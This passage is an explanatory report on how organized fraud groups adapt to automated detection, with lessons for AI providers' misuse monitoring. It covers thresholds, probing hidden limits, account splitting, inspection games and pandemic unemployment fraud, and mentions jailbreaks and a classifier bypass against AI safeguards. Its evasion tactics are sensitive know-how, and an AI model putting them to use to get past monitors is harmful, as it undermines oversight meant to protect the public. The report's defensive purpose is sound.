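# How organized adversaries adapt to automated detection, and what that means for AI misuse monitoring

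## How automated detection works in fraud control and at AI providers

Automated fraud detection uses software to sort payments, benefit applications and insurance claims into those an organization pays, those it refuses and those a person examines first. Banks, insurers and government agencies depend on it because they receive far more cases than their staff could read. AI providers, including Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), have built similar systems to find customers who use their models for prohibited purposes such as fraud or malware.

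These systems have to stop organized fraud groups as well as lone opportunists. An organized fraud group is two or more people who cooperate, usually with divided roles, to obtain money or access by deception. A group can study a check, share what it learns among its members and try a different approach, which a lone opportunist seldom has the time or money to do. The sequence of checks these groups face is much the same across industries.

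### From transaction to label

The simplest check is a fixed rule, which pairs a condition with an action. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing such rules, sorts them into rules that accept a transaction, raise an alert or decline it. When a transaction triggers several rules, a priority order determines which one applies. Staff can switch any rule on or off at any time. *Organized Fraud*, a July 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes similar "edit checks" at benefit agencies. If an applicant reports an income above the program's limit, the check rejects the application or sends it for screening.

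Data matching compares an application with outside records, such as tax files or lists of deaths. GAO reports that in November 2020 one state matched its unemployment rolls against tax returns and found 380,000 people who had received benefits without a recent return. Some of them may have had good reasons for not filing. The state managed to run this match only once, after it had granted the benefits. Matching also gives little protection against stolen identities, since the details belong to a real person and agree with the records.

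A statistical score covers cases that the rule writers did not foresee. Engineers train a model on past cases whose outcome they know, and the model then gives each new case a number between 0 and 1, typically the probability of fraud given the case's recorded features. In card payments, the informative features mostly describe the cardholder's habits. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) uses more than 30 million real transactions and compares each payment with, for example, what the cardholder had spent in the same country over the previous 24 hours.

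The score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold, the value above which the system blocks a case or sends it for review. The best threshold depends on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose a missed fraud costs a shop $100 and a wrongly refused customer costs it $5 in lost profit. Refusing a payment with fraud probability p saves 100p on average and loses 5(1 − p), so refusing saves money overall when p exceeds 5/105, or about 4.8%. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda by staff of the travel site Booking.com, points out that some losses, such as a damaged reputation, are hard to measure, and that fraudsters' changes of method make it hard to keep scores close to true probabilities. It also describes a third option, asking the customer for extra verification.

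For a card payment, all of this has to happen within about a tenth of a second. Nguyen and colleagues describe a real-time module of simple rules and models, tuned to seldom block genuine payments, which means it lets a large part of the fraud through. A slower module rescores payments afterwards and sends alerts to investigators, who can block the card. Benefit and insurance claims allow more time. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency behind the two largest US public health insurance programs, can suspend a supplier's payments or require a review before it pays. Unemployment offices, however, have to meet federal requirements for timely payment while they verify identities, so they are also under pressure to let cases through.

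The number of staff available to review alerts limits how low the alert threshold can be set. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a process in which a retail bank first sends the alert to the customer. If the customer doesn't answer, a specialist takes over. When the specialists have no time left, the bank drops the alert or leaves it in a backlog.

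The last step is the label, a later finding on whether a case was abuse. Engineers use labels to train the next model and evaluate the current one, but labels arrive late. On the payment system that Nguyen and colleagues studied, investigators had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most blocks came within a week to ten days, and investigators learned of some frauds only when cardholders reported them weeks later. Tax and colleagues give similar ranges for online commerce, where an investigator's finding takes minutes to days and notice from outside, such as from a card issuer, takes days to weeks.

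Labels are also skewed toward approved payments, because when the system blocks a payment, nobody learns for certain whether it was fraud. A company can correct for this by always approving a certain share of payments and checking which ones turn out to be fraud, though it then pays for the fraud in that share. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on card-fraud investigations, argues that random sampling is worthwhile because it finds patterns the existing models miss.

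### The layers at an AI provider

An AI provider's checks follow much the same order, except that the model itself can first decline the request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the release of its model Astra, lists the company's layers as trained refusals, safety classifiers, and offline detection and disruption. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. It trains Claude to recognise harmful requests even when users disguise them with clever framing or role-play, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Some harmful requests still get past refusals. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks (a jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

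The AI provider's equivalent of a fraud score comes from a misuse classifier, a model that scores requests to an AI system, or its answers, for signs of prohibited use. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once during a conversation, each for one kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Some checks run only after the answer has been sent, according to a 2025 Anthropic report on malicious uses of Claude.

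AI providers also have to choose a threshold, and for dangerous capabilities Anthropic made the opposite choice from the real-time card systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", under which the company deliberately sets the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Fable 5 to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. A card issuer that refused payments this readily would soon lose its customers. The two choose differently because a single missed harmful request can do far more harm, to the AI provider or the public, than a single missed fraudulent payment.

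Some misuse does not show in any single request, so account-level monitoring judges an account by its behaviour over time and its links to other accounts. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose an automated influence operation whose separate messages all look ordinary. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) likewise says that a pattern across conversations can reveal more about planned violence than one message does. The results can also change how the first layer treats an account. With Astra, OpenAI has the model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk.

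Investigators follow up on what automated systems flag and look for what those systems miss. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how they start with a lead from detection tools, partners or public sources, then work out what the actor did and, where the evidence allows, who it was. They then ban the accounts and use the findings to improve classifiers. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, and a ban can extend to the user's other accounts and to attempts to open new ones. Extending a ban in this way depends on account linking, which means using shared details, payments, devices or behaviour to find accounts run by the same people.

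The provider uses the investigators' findings as labels. Card issuers get many of their labels from cardholders who check their statements and report charges they don't recognize, but victims of a scam written with a chatbot receive no similar record showing that a chatbot was used.

### Why most flags fall on honest users

The rarity of abuse limits what any detector can do. A hypothetical provider has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to organized actors. Its detector catches 99% of those 1,000 and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags one legitimate account in a thousand.

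| | Organized actors | Everyone else | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 9,999 | 10,989 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,011 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 10,989 flags are correct, or 9%. In general, if b is the share of accounts that are bad, c the share of bad accounts that the detector catches and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is bc / (bc + (1 − b)f). When b is one in ten thousand, this share depends almost entirely on f. Catching every bad account would leave it at about 9%, while cutting false positives to a tenth would raise it to about half.

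A provider that banned accounts on the flag alone would ban ten honest customers for every organized actor. If each flag took 15 minutes to review, one person would need more than a year to review them all. The usual solution is to run a second check on only the flagged accounts. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, 980 bad accounts and 10 good ones would remain flagged. In practice, the errors overlap. For example, a security researcher whose requests trigger a classifier is likely to trigger an account-level monitor as well.

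Real error rates are hard to find. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The January 2026 edition of the same page reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the previous six months. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11% while bans grew nearly eightfold. This could mean that the larger sweep caught more people by mistake or that reviewers became more lenient. The totals are also a poor guide to false positives because honest users may leave without appealing, and the bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic does not serve.

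### What organization adds

The numbers in that table would be the same whether a thousand bad accounts were run by a thousand unconnected people or by fifty groups. But groups can do more than people acting alone, and they leave different traces.

GAO sorts the groups that defraud public programs into three types, which can overlap. Organized criminal enterprises are generally large and resemble companies, with separate cells that obtain stolen identities, file the documents and move the money. Groups organized around a program draw on people familiar with it, such as beneficiaries, administrators, contractors and tax preparers. Opportunistically organized groups are smaller and simpler, with someone learning of a scheme and recruiting friends or relatives in return for a fee. The cases involve anywhere from two people to hundreds.

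In GAO's account, the scheme has four stages. The group first gathers materials, including stolen and synthetic identities (a synthetic identity is an invented person built from real and false details) and information about the program's controls, so it starts studying the detector before it files the first false claim. It then files at volume, sometimes with bots and AI tools that submit large numbers of applications within minutes, which leaves reviewers less time for each document. To evade detection, it masks its location, hides its owners behind shell companies or mixes fraudulent business with real business. Finally, it launders the money, often through money mules, people who receive stolen funds and pass them on. When a program detects the scheme, groups tend to move to another scheme or another program. Moving to a new target, channel or method after a defence closes the first one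 is called displacement.

Working at this scale has a price for the group. Federal and state officials told GAO that most signs of fraud are the same for groups and individuals, but that three can mark a group:

- scale, such as thousands of applications within a short period;
- connections, such as the same personal details behind many participants;
- outliers, such as reimbursement claims that make no sense given the distances or times involved.

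Links between accounts do the most to improve the ratio of bad accounts to honest ones among those flagged in the previous example. Analysts can start from a single suspicious address and find hundreds of applicants who share it. If the thousand bad accounts belonged to fifty groups of twenty, each confirmed account might lead to nineteen more, while honest accounts flagged by mistake would mostly not lead to bad ones. Students in one dormitory also share an address, so a link justifies investigation but doesn't prove wrongdoing. Large-scale activity is becoming a weaker sign of organization because bots and AI can let one person do about as much as a group.

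It is harder to establish how much fraud is organized. GAO reviewed Department of Justice statements and court documents from March 2020 to December 2024 and found that 46% of the 1,875 defendants convicted of pandemic-fraud offenses with final charges on record, or about 860 people, had faced conspiracy charges. GAO treats a conspiracy charge only as an indicator of group activity, and some of these defendants may have been convicted only of other charges. The figure can include two relatives who filed one false application together as well as members of a syndicate, but it omits organizers abroad who were never brought to court. Because GAO counted defendants, a convicted ring of ten counts ten times as much as one person acting alone, regardless of how much they stole.

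### Adversarial drift

A detector trained on last year's abuse loses accuracy as abuse changes. Adversarial drift is the part of that change that abusers cause by trying to evade the detector. Tax and colleagues distinguish it from natural drift, which has other causes, such as the season, a pandemic or a redesigned payment page. A redesign tends to shift the data overnight, while fraudsters' changes are more often gradual because they do more of what got through and less of what failed. They also occasionally retry old methods to check whether the system still catches them.

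A fraudster usually knows at once whether a payment went through. The defender may not learn whether the payment was fraudulent for a week or more, and never learns this about payments it blocked. This makes it worthwhile for fraud groups to send small or harmless-looking payments to find out what the detector lets through. Users of an AI model see a refusal just as quickly, but they do not see whether a slower monitor has flagged their account, which is one advantage of running checks out of sight.

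Late labels can hide drift. If fraudsters begin to send cases unlike any before, the distribution of the cases' recorded features, P(X), changes, and an alarm for unusual traffic can detect it. If they imitate honest customers instead, P(X) may hardly change, but the probability that a case with those features is fraud, P(y | X), does, and the defender cannot see that change until labels arrive. Tax and colleagues note that e-commerce companies have the computing power to retrain their models daily, so fresh labels are the scarcer resource. An investigator who spots a new attack can write a rule to block it until the model can detect it, though the rule may soon stop working too.

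Officials told GAO they were continuously "one step" behind organized groups. But these groups are also constrained, because fraudsters cannot directly set the values a detector uses and can influence them only by acting on the platform. A thief with a stolen card number chooses the shop and the amount but cannot change the cardholder's past habits. Tax and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was still limited insight into how fraudsters respond and adapt under such constraints. Formal models of a strategic adversary try to fill that gap.

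## What models of a strategic adversary predict

Engineers usually train a detector as if future cases will come from the same source as past ones, whatever the detector does. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues instead treated detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary who alters malicious cases to get past it. Their main example was email spam, where spammers beat early filters by adding innocent words to their messages, then found new tricks when filter designers caught up. They listed fraud detection among the fields with the same pattern.

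### Choosing a disguise

The adversary starts with a case x, such as the payment or message it would send if nobody were checking, and can submit a different case x' instead. Its problem is to

choose x' to maximize G × pass(x') − c(x, x'),

where pass(x') is 1 if the detector lets x' through and 0 if it does not, G is the gain from getting through, and c(x, x') is the cost of changing x into x'. Leaving x alone costs nothing. The cost includes lost usefulness as well as money and effort, since a spammer won't edit an email until it no longer sells the product.

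In this model, the adversary finds the cheapest way to disguise a case so that it passes, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum cost camouflage, and uses it only if it costs less than G. Suppose a payment's fraud score must fall by 3 points for it to pass. One change lowers the score by 3 points and costs $25, another lowers it by 2 points for $10, and a third lowers it by 1 point for $8. The cheapest disguise combines the two smaller changes for $18, and the adversary uses it if getting through is worth more than $18. A spam filter that the researchers designed to account for this calculation greatly outperformed a standard one.

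*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies nearly the same formula to a wider group of people. It has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant may then change the input at a cost. Contestant need not be dishonest. For example, if a school learns that children from homes with many books do well and starts admitting students on that basis, parents can buy books without intending to read them.

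Under either model, an adversary facing a known limit tends to do best by changing a case just enough to meet it. Imagine a benefit program that automatically pays claims of up to $10,000 and reviews anything larger, and suppose that review stops 40% of false claims. A fraudster with paperwork for a false claim of $12,000 can expect $7,200 from filing it in full and $10,000 from trimming it to the limit. Trimming it to $9,000 would give up $1,000 for no benefit. Trimming to the limit pays more than filing in full for any false claim between $10,000 and about $16,667, because 60% of the full amount is then less than $10,000. False claims in that range therefore pile up at $10,000, leaving fewer just above the limit. Researchers have looked in pandemic loan records for this kind of bunching, an unusual concentration of cases just inside a known threshold.

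A designer who foresees these moves can raise the threshold. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example with scores from 1 to 100, where everyone with 50 or more is qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 and each extra point costs a third. If the threshold is 50, unqualified applicants at 48 and 49 raise their scores to reach it. If the threshold is 52, applicants at 50 and 51 still find this worthwhile, but those at 49 gain nothing, because the three points they need cost as much as acceptance is worth. Every decision is now correct, but some qualified applicants have had to raise their scores to be accepted. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, show that stricter thresholds benefit the institution at the expense of the people it judges.

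In fraud control, a stricter limit burdens honest people differently, because most of them cannot adjust their claims. Someone with a genuine loss of $9,000 can honestly report only that amount. If the program lowered its limit from $10,000 to $8,000, fraudsters would file claims at $8,000, and every honest claim between $8,000 and $10,000 would go to review.

A defender also has to estimate the adversary's costs, and the estimate will be somewhat wrong. Hardt and colleagues tested how much such errors matter, using spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers adapted only slightly and the assumed costs were very inaccurate.

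### Learning a hidden limit

In Dalvi's model, the adversary knows everything about the detector. Lowd and Meek (2005) call this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. In their model, the adversary starts with one case that the detector blocks and one that it passes, and learns the rest by experimenting on the detector, which is called probing.

An adversary can find a single fixed limit very quickly. Suppose a check blocks payments above some amount between $0 and $1,024. A payment of $512 shows which half of the range contains the limit, and each further payment halves what remains. Ten yes-or-no answers locate the limit to within $1, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. If the limit could be anywhere up to about $1 million, twenty answers would be enough. The search works because each answer is immediate and always correct, so it permanently rules out half the remaining possibilities.

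Real detectors weigh many features, but this gives the defender only limited protection. Lowd and Meek studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. When the features are continuous quantities such as amounts, an adversary can find a case that passes with almost as little change as possible, and the number of queries it needs grows only moderately with the number of features. When the features are yes-or-no facts, even working out which of them matter can be computationally intractable. The adversary can still find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, so it can evade a detector that it only partly understands. The rules that resist this probing are those that pass only a few exact combinations of features, because an outsider can find those combinations only by guessing or by exhaustive search.

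Wrong answers slow the search down. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, finding one of n possible positions takes about

log₂(n) / (1 − H(p)) answers, where H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) measures how much uncertainty an answer leaves, and it reaches 1 when p is one half and the answers are worthless. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) states that, for large n, this many answers are both necessary and sufficient on average. For the $1,024 range, the formula gives:

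| Share of answers that are wrong | Answers needed (approximate) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 25% | 53 |
| 40% | 344 |

These figures leave out smaller terms that matter when n is modest. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) gives a fuller bound, which Burnashev and Zigangirov published in 1974. An adversary who wants to be 99% sure of the result needs at most about 97 answers on average under that bound when a quarter of the answers are wrong.

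To add this much noise, the defender would have to refuse a quarter of honest payments below the limit and let through a quarter of those above it. Some noise arises anyway, because human reviewers disagree about borderline cases. Gretta and Price analyze searches like this, where the chance of a "yes" changes gradually and the searcher accepts an approximate answer. A fraudster can also accept an approximate answer, by keeping payments a little further below the estimated limit.

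Delaying answers burdens honest customers less. If every answer takes a week, a group that finds the limit by halving the search range ten times needs ten weeks, and the defender may have moved the limit by then. The group can finish sooner by submitting many amounts at once, but it then needs far more cases, with 62 for two rounds (31 in each) and 1,023 for a single round.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) points out that a fraudster who tests a card-payment system loses some cards to blocks. Detectors also judge a payment against the card's past use, so a result from one card may not carry over to another. Payments arrive in a stream, so the fraudster has to decide on each opportunity as it comes and cannot reverse the decision. Lunghi and colleagues still expect a group with enough cards to get past a detector that is not state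 of the art.

Defenders often respond by keeping their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak solution, since rules leak and outsiders can infer them from outcomes. Secrecy can also reduce accuracy. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) defines a "price of opacity", the extra error a classifier makes when the people it judges cannot see it, and gives a condition under which this extra error is positive. A designer who raises the threshold because they expect qualified people to adapt to meet it will reject some of those people if they don't know what it is. This is a stronger argument for openness in school admissions than in fraud control, where honest cardholders rarely adjust their behavior to the detector.

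### Checking at random

A defender can also make checks unpredictable. Game theorists began studying inspection in the 1960s for arms control, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses, including auditing and insurance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) builds on an early model by Melvin Dresher in which an inspector has too few inspections to cover every time period and the other side can count the inspections.

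The smallest version of the inspection game has two periods, one inspection and one possible violation. The violator gains 1 if it escapes and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. Let p be the probability that the inspector inspects in the first period. Violating at once yields (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p on average. Waiting yields p, because the violator sees whether the inspection has already happened and cheats in the second period only if it has. The inspector does best by making these equal, which gives p = 1/3 and leaves the violator an expected gain of 1/3. Choosing the period by a fair coin toss is worse for the inspector, because the violator can then expect to gain 1/2 by waiting.

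If the violator could not see whether an inspection had taken place, the coin toss would be the right choice and the violator's expected gain would fall to zero. Hidden checks therefore help the defender even if everyone knows they exist.

Von Stengel extends the model to repeated violations with different rewards. The inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so the inspector can follow it without knowing about the ones it missed. If the inspector can commit to the schedule in advance, the other side obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain.

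These predictions depend on what the violator stands to lose. If a violator gains g by succeeding and loses L by being caught, cheating is not worthwhile once the inspector checks more than g / (g + L) of cases. With a gain of $100 and a loss of $900, the inspector has to check more than 10% of cases. With the same gain, if the only loss is a $20 account, that rises to more than 83%. Von Stengel's game also ends when a violation is detected, but a banned customer may be able to come back under another name.

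The designer can also make the decision partly random. In the example with scores from 1 to 100, the designer could accept a third of applicants at 49, two thirds at 50 and everyone from 51 up. An extra point would then raise the chance of acceptance by at most a third and would cost a third of the value of acceptance, so nobody would gain by raising their score. The designer would make some mistakes at 49 and 50. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of costs, the most efficient scheme gives nobody a reason to change their features.

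Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, show that the best random mixture of classifiers is at least as accurate as the best fixed classifier, since a fixed classifier is a mixture with one member. They also prove that the mixture is strictly more accurate if the best fixed classifier makes some errors and there are two equally good ones that no single disguise can beat both of. The adversary then has to guess which classifier it will face. If it finds out before it responds, it faces a fixed rule again, so *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) treats the two situations as separate models.

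Two obstacles limit the use of random decisions. The law may require identical applicants to receive identical outcomes. The designer is also constantly tempted to switch to a fixed limit at the true cutoff, which would be more accurate once nobody is gaming the system. But after the switch, the gaming would start again.

### What an account has to earn

When a group works through disposable accounts, most of the cost of evading detection is the cost of replacing banned accounts. Researchers have collected real account prices, but this example uses invented numbers. If an account costs $20 and earns $4 a day until the provider bans it, it must last five days on average to break even. At $60, it must last fifteen. If the provider is equally likely to catch the account each day, the group breaks even at a daily detection rate of 20% when accounts cost $20, but only about 6.7% when they cost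 $60. A provider can therefore make the business unprofitable by making accounts harder to obtain as well as by catching them sooner.

Many monitors apply their limits to each account separately, which gives the group a reason to spread its work across accounts. If a provider looks closely at any account that sends more than 100 requests a day, a group that needs 1,000 can use ten accounts, and banning one of them then removes only a tenth of its capacity.

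This works only while the accounts look unrelated. Suppose the provider has a 2% chance of catching any given account each day. An isolated account that costs $20 lasts fifty days on average and earns a $180 profit. If twenty accounts share a device or a payment card, and the provider shuts them all down when it catches one, the chance of losing the whole set on any day is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Their average life falls to three days, and each loses about $8. Account linking can therefore make a profitable operation lose money even if the detector that finds the first account doesn't improve.

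The original models contain a single detector, but a fraud group can usually choose among several targets, and it will prefer the one that leaves the most profit after the cost of evasion. Suppose it makes $50 a case through one channel and could make $30 through another. If a new check adds $40 a case to the cost of using the first channel, profit there falls to $10, so the group moves to the second and makes $30. The operator of the first channel will see that group's fraud disappear, although the group's profit has fallen by only $20 a case.

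Groups can also trade what they learn. A limit only has to be found once, and then anyone who knows it can use it. Suppose finding a limit uses up ten $20 accounts, and knowing it would earn a fraudster $50. A fraudster who searched for it alone would lose $150. Someone who found it and sold it to ten such fraudsters for $25 each would make a $50 profit, and each buyer would gain $25.

### Six predictions

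Dalvi and colleagues themselves thought it highly unrealistic to expect an opponent to play optimally. The predictions below require only that groups notice what works, keep track of the resources it takes, and do more of what brings a net gain.

1. Organized actors test small before scaling up. Records should show low-value or harmless-looking cases shortly before a surge of the same kind. The pattern will be weaker where each test uses up something scarce, where answers arrive late, or where small cases reveal little about how the detector treats large ones. A group also has no need to test a rule that the program has published or an insider has described.

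2. They gather just inside known limits. This requires a limit that is stable and known, and a disguise that costs more the further it moves a case. If the detector combines many features, the cases may gather along a boundary that no chart of a single quantity would show. Cautious groups may also leave a margin. Bunching is not proof of fraud, because honest people respond to published limits as well, for example by asking for the maximum that a program allows.

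3. They spread activity over many identities. The prediction assumes that identities are cheap and that the defender judges each one separately. Where identities are expensive, or where one discovery exposes the rest, a group does better with a few accounts that it maintains carefully.

4. They move when a channel closes. Displacement needs another channel that is still profitable after the cost of switching. A group whose skills, stolen data or inside contacts suit only one program may stop instead, and so may a group whose alternatives were barely profitable to begin with.

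5. They share or sell working methods. A method keeps its resale value only if it works for other people and goes on working once they use it. If wide use would alert the defender, the discoverer has reason to keep quiet. If the defender gives each account a different, randomly chosen limit, there is little to sell. Buyers must also have some way of telling a real method from a worthless one.

6. Costlier evasion lowers total harm even when some evasion succeeds. Take three schemes whose accounts each last ten days and yield $3, $4 and $8 a day. All three are profitable when an account costs $20, and only the last one is when it costs $60. That scheme still gets past the detector, but the other two have stopped. The prediction assumes that harm roughly follows profit and that the remaining group does not expand to fill the gap. It fails for an actor who values success more than any cost the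 defender can impose, such as a well-funded state agency, and for misuse so dangerous that a single success does most of the damage.

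## Investigations of pandemic unemployment fraud

In March 2020, as COVID-19 closed businesses across the United States, Congress created several new unemployment benefits, and identity thieves began claiming them within weeks. Auditors, prosecutors and journalists later reconstructed what the thieves did, how the states tightened their checks and how the fraud changed in response. Their findings provide a first test of the six predictions.

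### Why the new benefits attracted identity thieves

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance under federal rules. For regular benefits, staff review the application and can ask the former employer about it. GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2024) describes how the new program of that name left out this step. The program covered self-employed people and others without regular benefits, many of whom had no employer to ask. For the first nine months, states let applicants "self-certify", accepting their own statement that they had lost work because of the pandemic.

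A fraudster therefore needed little more than a real person's name, date of birth and Social Security number, and data matching would rarely reveal the theft. In the regular program, an employer might have told the state that the person was still working, but under self-certification there was often nobody to challenge the claim until the victim found out.

An accepted claim also paid well. The program's own benefit averaged $232 a week, and the federal government added $600 a week until the end of July 2020. States could also backdate claims to cover weeks before the application. GAO found one claim on which a state had paid more than $9,000 before rejecting it after about a month because the claimant had not completed an identity check.

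Many states didn't use the checks they had. ProPublica reported in 2021 that, according to the Labor Department's inspector general, 20 states had failed to run all the required database matches. Somebody used a single Social Security number to file claims in 40 states, and 29 of them paid a total of $222,532. In *Why Unemployment Insurance Fraud Surged During the Pandemic* (2024), the federal Pandemic Response Accountability Committee attributed part of the problem to workload. It reported that states processed 15 times as many claims in the first three months of the pandemic as in the same months of 2019, and that many moved staff from fraud prevention to claims processing to keep up.

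GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud in the unemployment programs totaled between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or about 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid. GAO examined a sample of payments, matched them against other federal databases and projected the results to the whole system. The Labor Department argued that this method probably overstated the fraud, but GAO disagreed. The states had identified only $5.3 billion as fraudulent, roughly 4% to 5% of GAO's estimate, and had recovered $1.2 billion. Definitions explain part of the difference. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022) uses "measure" only for fraud confirmed by a court or another formal process, while an "estimate" includes unproven cases.

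### Scattered Canary and Abidemi Rufai

Agari, an email security company, had followed a Nigerian cybercrime group for years and named it Scattered Canary. According to Agari, the group began with Craigslist scams in 2009 and moved on to phishing, tax fraud and card fraud before it started targeting government agencies in 2017. It already knew how to defraud public programs when the pandemic benefits appeared.

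In May 2020, Agari published a partial record of the group's claims:

| Dates in 2020 | Target | Claims Agari observed |
|---|---|---|
| April 15–29 | Federal stimulus payments | At least 82, of which at least 30 were successful |
| From April 29 | Washington State unemployment | At least 174 |
| May 15–16 | Massachusetts unemployment | At least 17, all successful |
| May 17 | Hawaii unemployment | 2 |

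The group opened its accounts on government websites with 259 variations of one email address. The websites treated these as separate addresses, but all the mail arrived in a single inbox. The group also collected payments through 47 prepaid card accounts, each in the name of the person whose identity it was using. These methods fit the prediction that groups spread their activity over many identities when a defender judges each identity separately. A state that had recognized the variations as one address could have linked the claims.

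The timing also looks like displacement. The security news site Krebs on Security (2020) reported on May 16 that Washington had just halted unemployment payments for two days after finding more than $1.6 million in false claims. Scattered Canary's claims in Massachusetts began the same week. But Agari did not report that the group had stopped filing in Washington, and it suspected the group of involvement in fraud against several other states, so the group may have been expanding rather than moving. The two claims in Hawaii could have been a small test before a larger wave. Agari expected more claims to follow, but it published its findings too early to see whether they did.

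FBI agents arrested Abidemi Rufai, an aide to the governor of Ogun State in Nigeria, at a New York airport in May 2021. In September 2022, a federal judge sentenced him to five years in prison for wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. According to the Justice Department's *Nigerian state official sentenced to 5 years in prison* (2022), he had used the stolen identities of more than 20,000 Americans since 2017 and had tried to obtain nearly $2.4 million from several programs. He agreed to repay $604,260.

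The table combines the department's figures with the number of Washington claims that ProPublica reported from the prosecution's case.

| Program | False claims | Paid out | Average per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane relief, 2017 | 49 | $6,500 | $133 |
| Tax refunds, 2017–2020 | 675 | $90,877 | $135 |
| Small business disaster loans, 2020 | 19 | $10,000 | $526 |
| Washington unemployment benefits | More than 100 | $350,763 | Up to about $3,500 |

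Rufai earned roughly 25 times as much from each unemployment claim in Washington as from each tax claim, and he also filed unemployment claims in at least 17 other states. Nothing in the record suggests that a new defense had forced him out of tax fraud. The larger payouts explain his move to unemployment fraud at least as well as tighter tax defenses would.

Like Scattered Canary, Rufai used many variations of one email address, though neither Agari nor the Justice Department connects him with the group. Tax investigators had been looking into that address for several years and had connected it to 652 refund applications, which could have warned Washington if the agencies had shared data. ProPublica found the same technique in the case of another Nigerian national, whom investigators accused of obtaining more than $489,000 from 15 states. Apparently separate offenders who use the same method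 may have learned it from a common source, though they could also have discovered it independently.

### The trade in guides

Newcomers to unemployment fraud could buy instructions instead of studying a state's system themselves. ProPublica reviewed messages on more than 25 chat forums, some of which had thousands of participants. Sellers offered guides, which they called "sauces", to filing false claims in particular states, along with stolen identities and advice on which states were still paying. The guides included screenshots of application forms and warnings about behavior that might trigger anti-fraud software. One guide for New York described a hidden check on how applicants filled in the form.

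Guides went out of date as states changed their systems, and sellers soon offered replacements. In late June 2021, one seller repeatedly advertised a new method for California, while members of two channels devoted to Maryland were discussing a switch to Pennsylvania. Maryland had recently reported about 508,000 potentially fraudulent claims in six weeks, and Pennsylvania officials said they had noticed an increase. The messages are unusually direct evidence that fraudsters planned to move between states, but they do not show that the same people caused Pennsylvania's increase.

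The prices were low compared with the promised returns. One seller wanted $200 in Bitcoin for a Michigan guide, and another forum offered identity profiles tailored to a chosen state for $70 each. A seller of a Pennsylvania guide promised $700 a week. Sellers may have sold working methods at these prices because each false claim also needs an identity, an account to receive the money and someone's time, and they could run short of these long before a method stopped working. It is also possible that many of the guides were worthless.

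Buyers worried about being cheated. One forum offered an escrow service, which holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers, and sellers posted photographs of cash and screenshots of payments to prove that their methods worked. One package still included a guide to a federal loan program that had already ended, and Michigan's unemployment agency dismissed the claims about its system as false advertising. The forums support the prediction that groups sell what they learn, but an advertisement is evidence only that someone hoped to find a buyer. Methods also pass between people who know each other, and chat forums are a poor place to look for that kind of sharing.

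An engineer at the security company F5 told ProPublica that fraud groups also hired workers in countries including China, Brazil and Bolivia to type stolen details into state websites. Hiring them could cost less than writing a bot and updating it whenever a state changed its form. A defense that stops only automated applications may therefore do little more than lead fraud groups to use hired workers instead.

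### How the states tightened their checks

GAO surveyed the unemployment agencies of all 50 states and the District of Columbia in 2023, and 47 states and the District responded. They reported when they had used each kind of check in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance.

| Check | April 2020 | June 2020 | Peak month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside identity verification service | 18.8% | 29.2% | 79.2% |
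| Government-issued ID | 35.4% | 58.3% | 85.4% |
| Internet address of the applicant | 47.9% | 68.8% | 87.5% |
| Data analytics | 43.8% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

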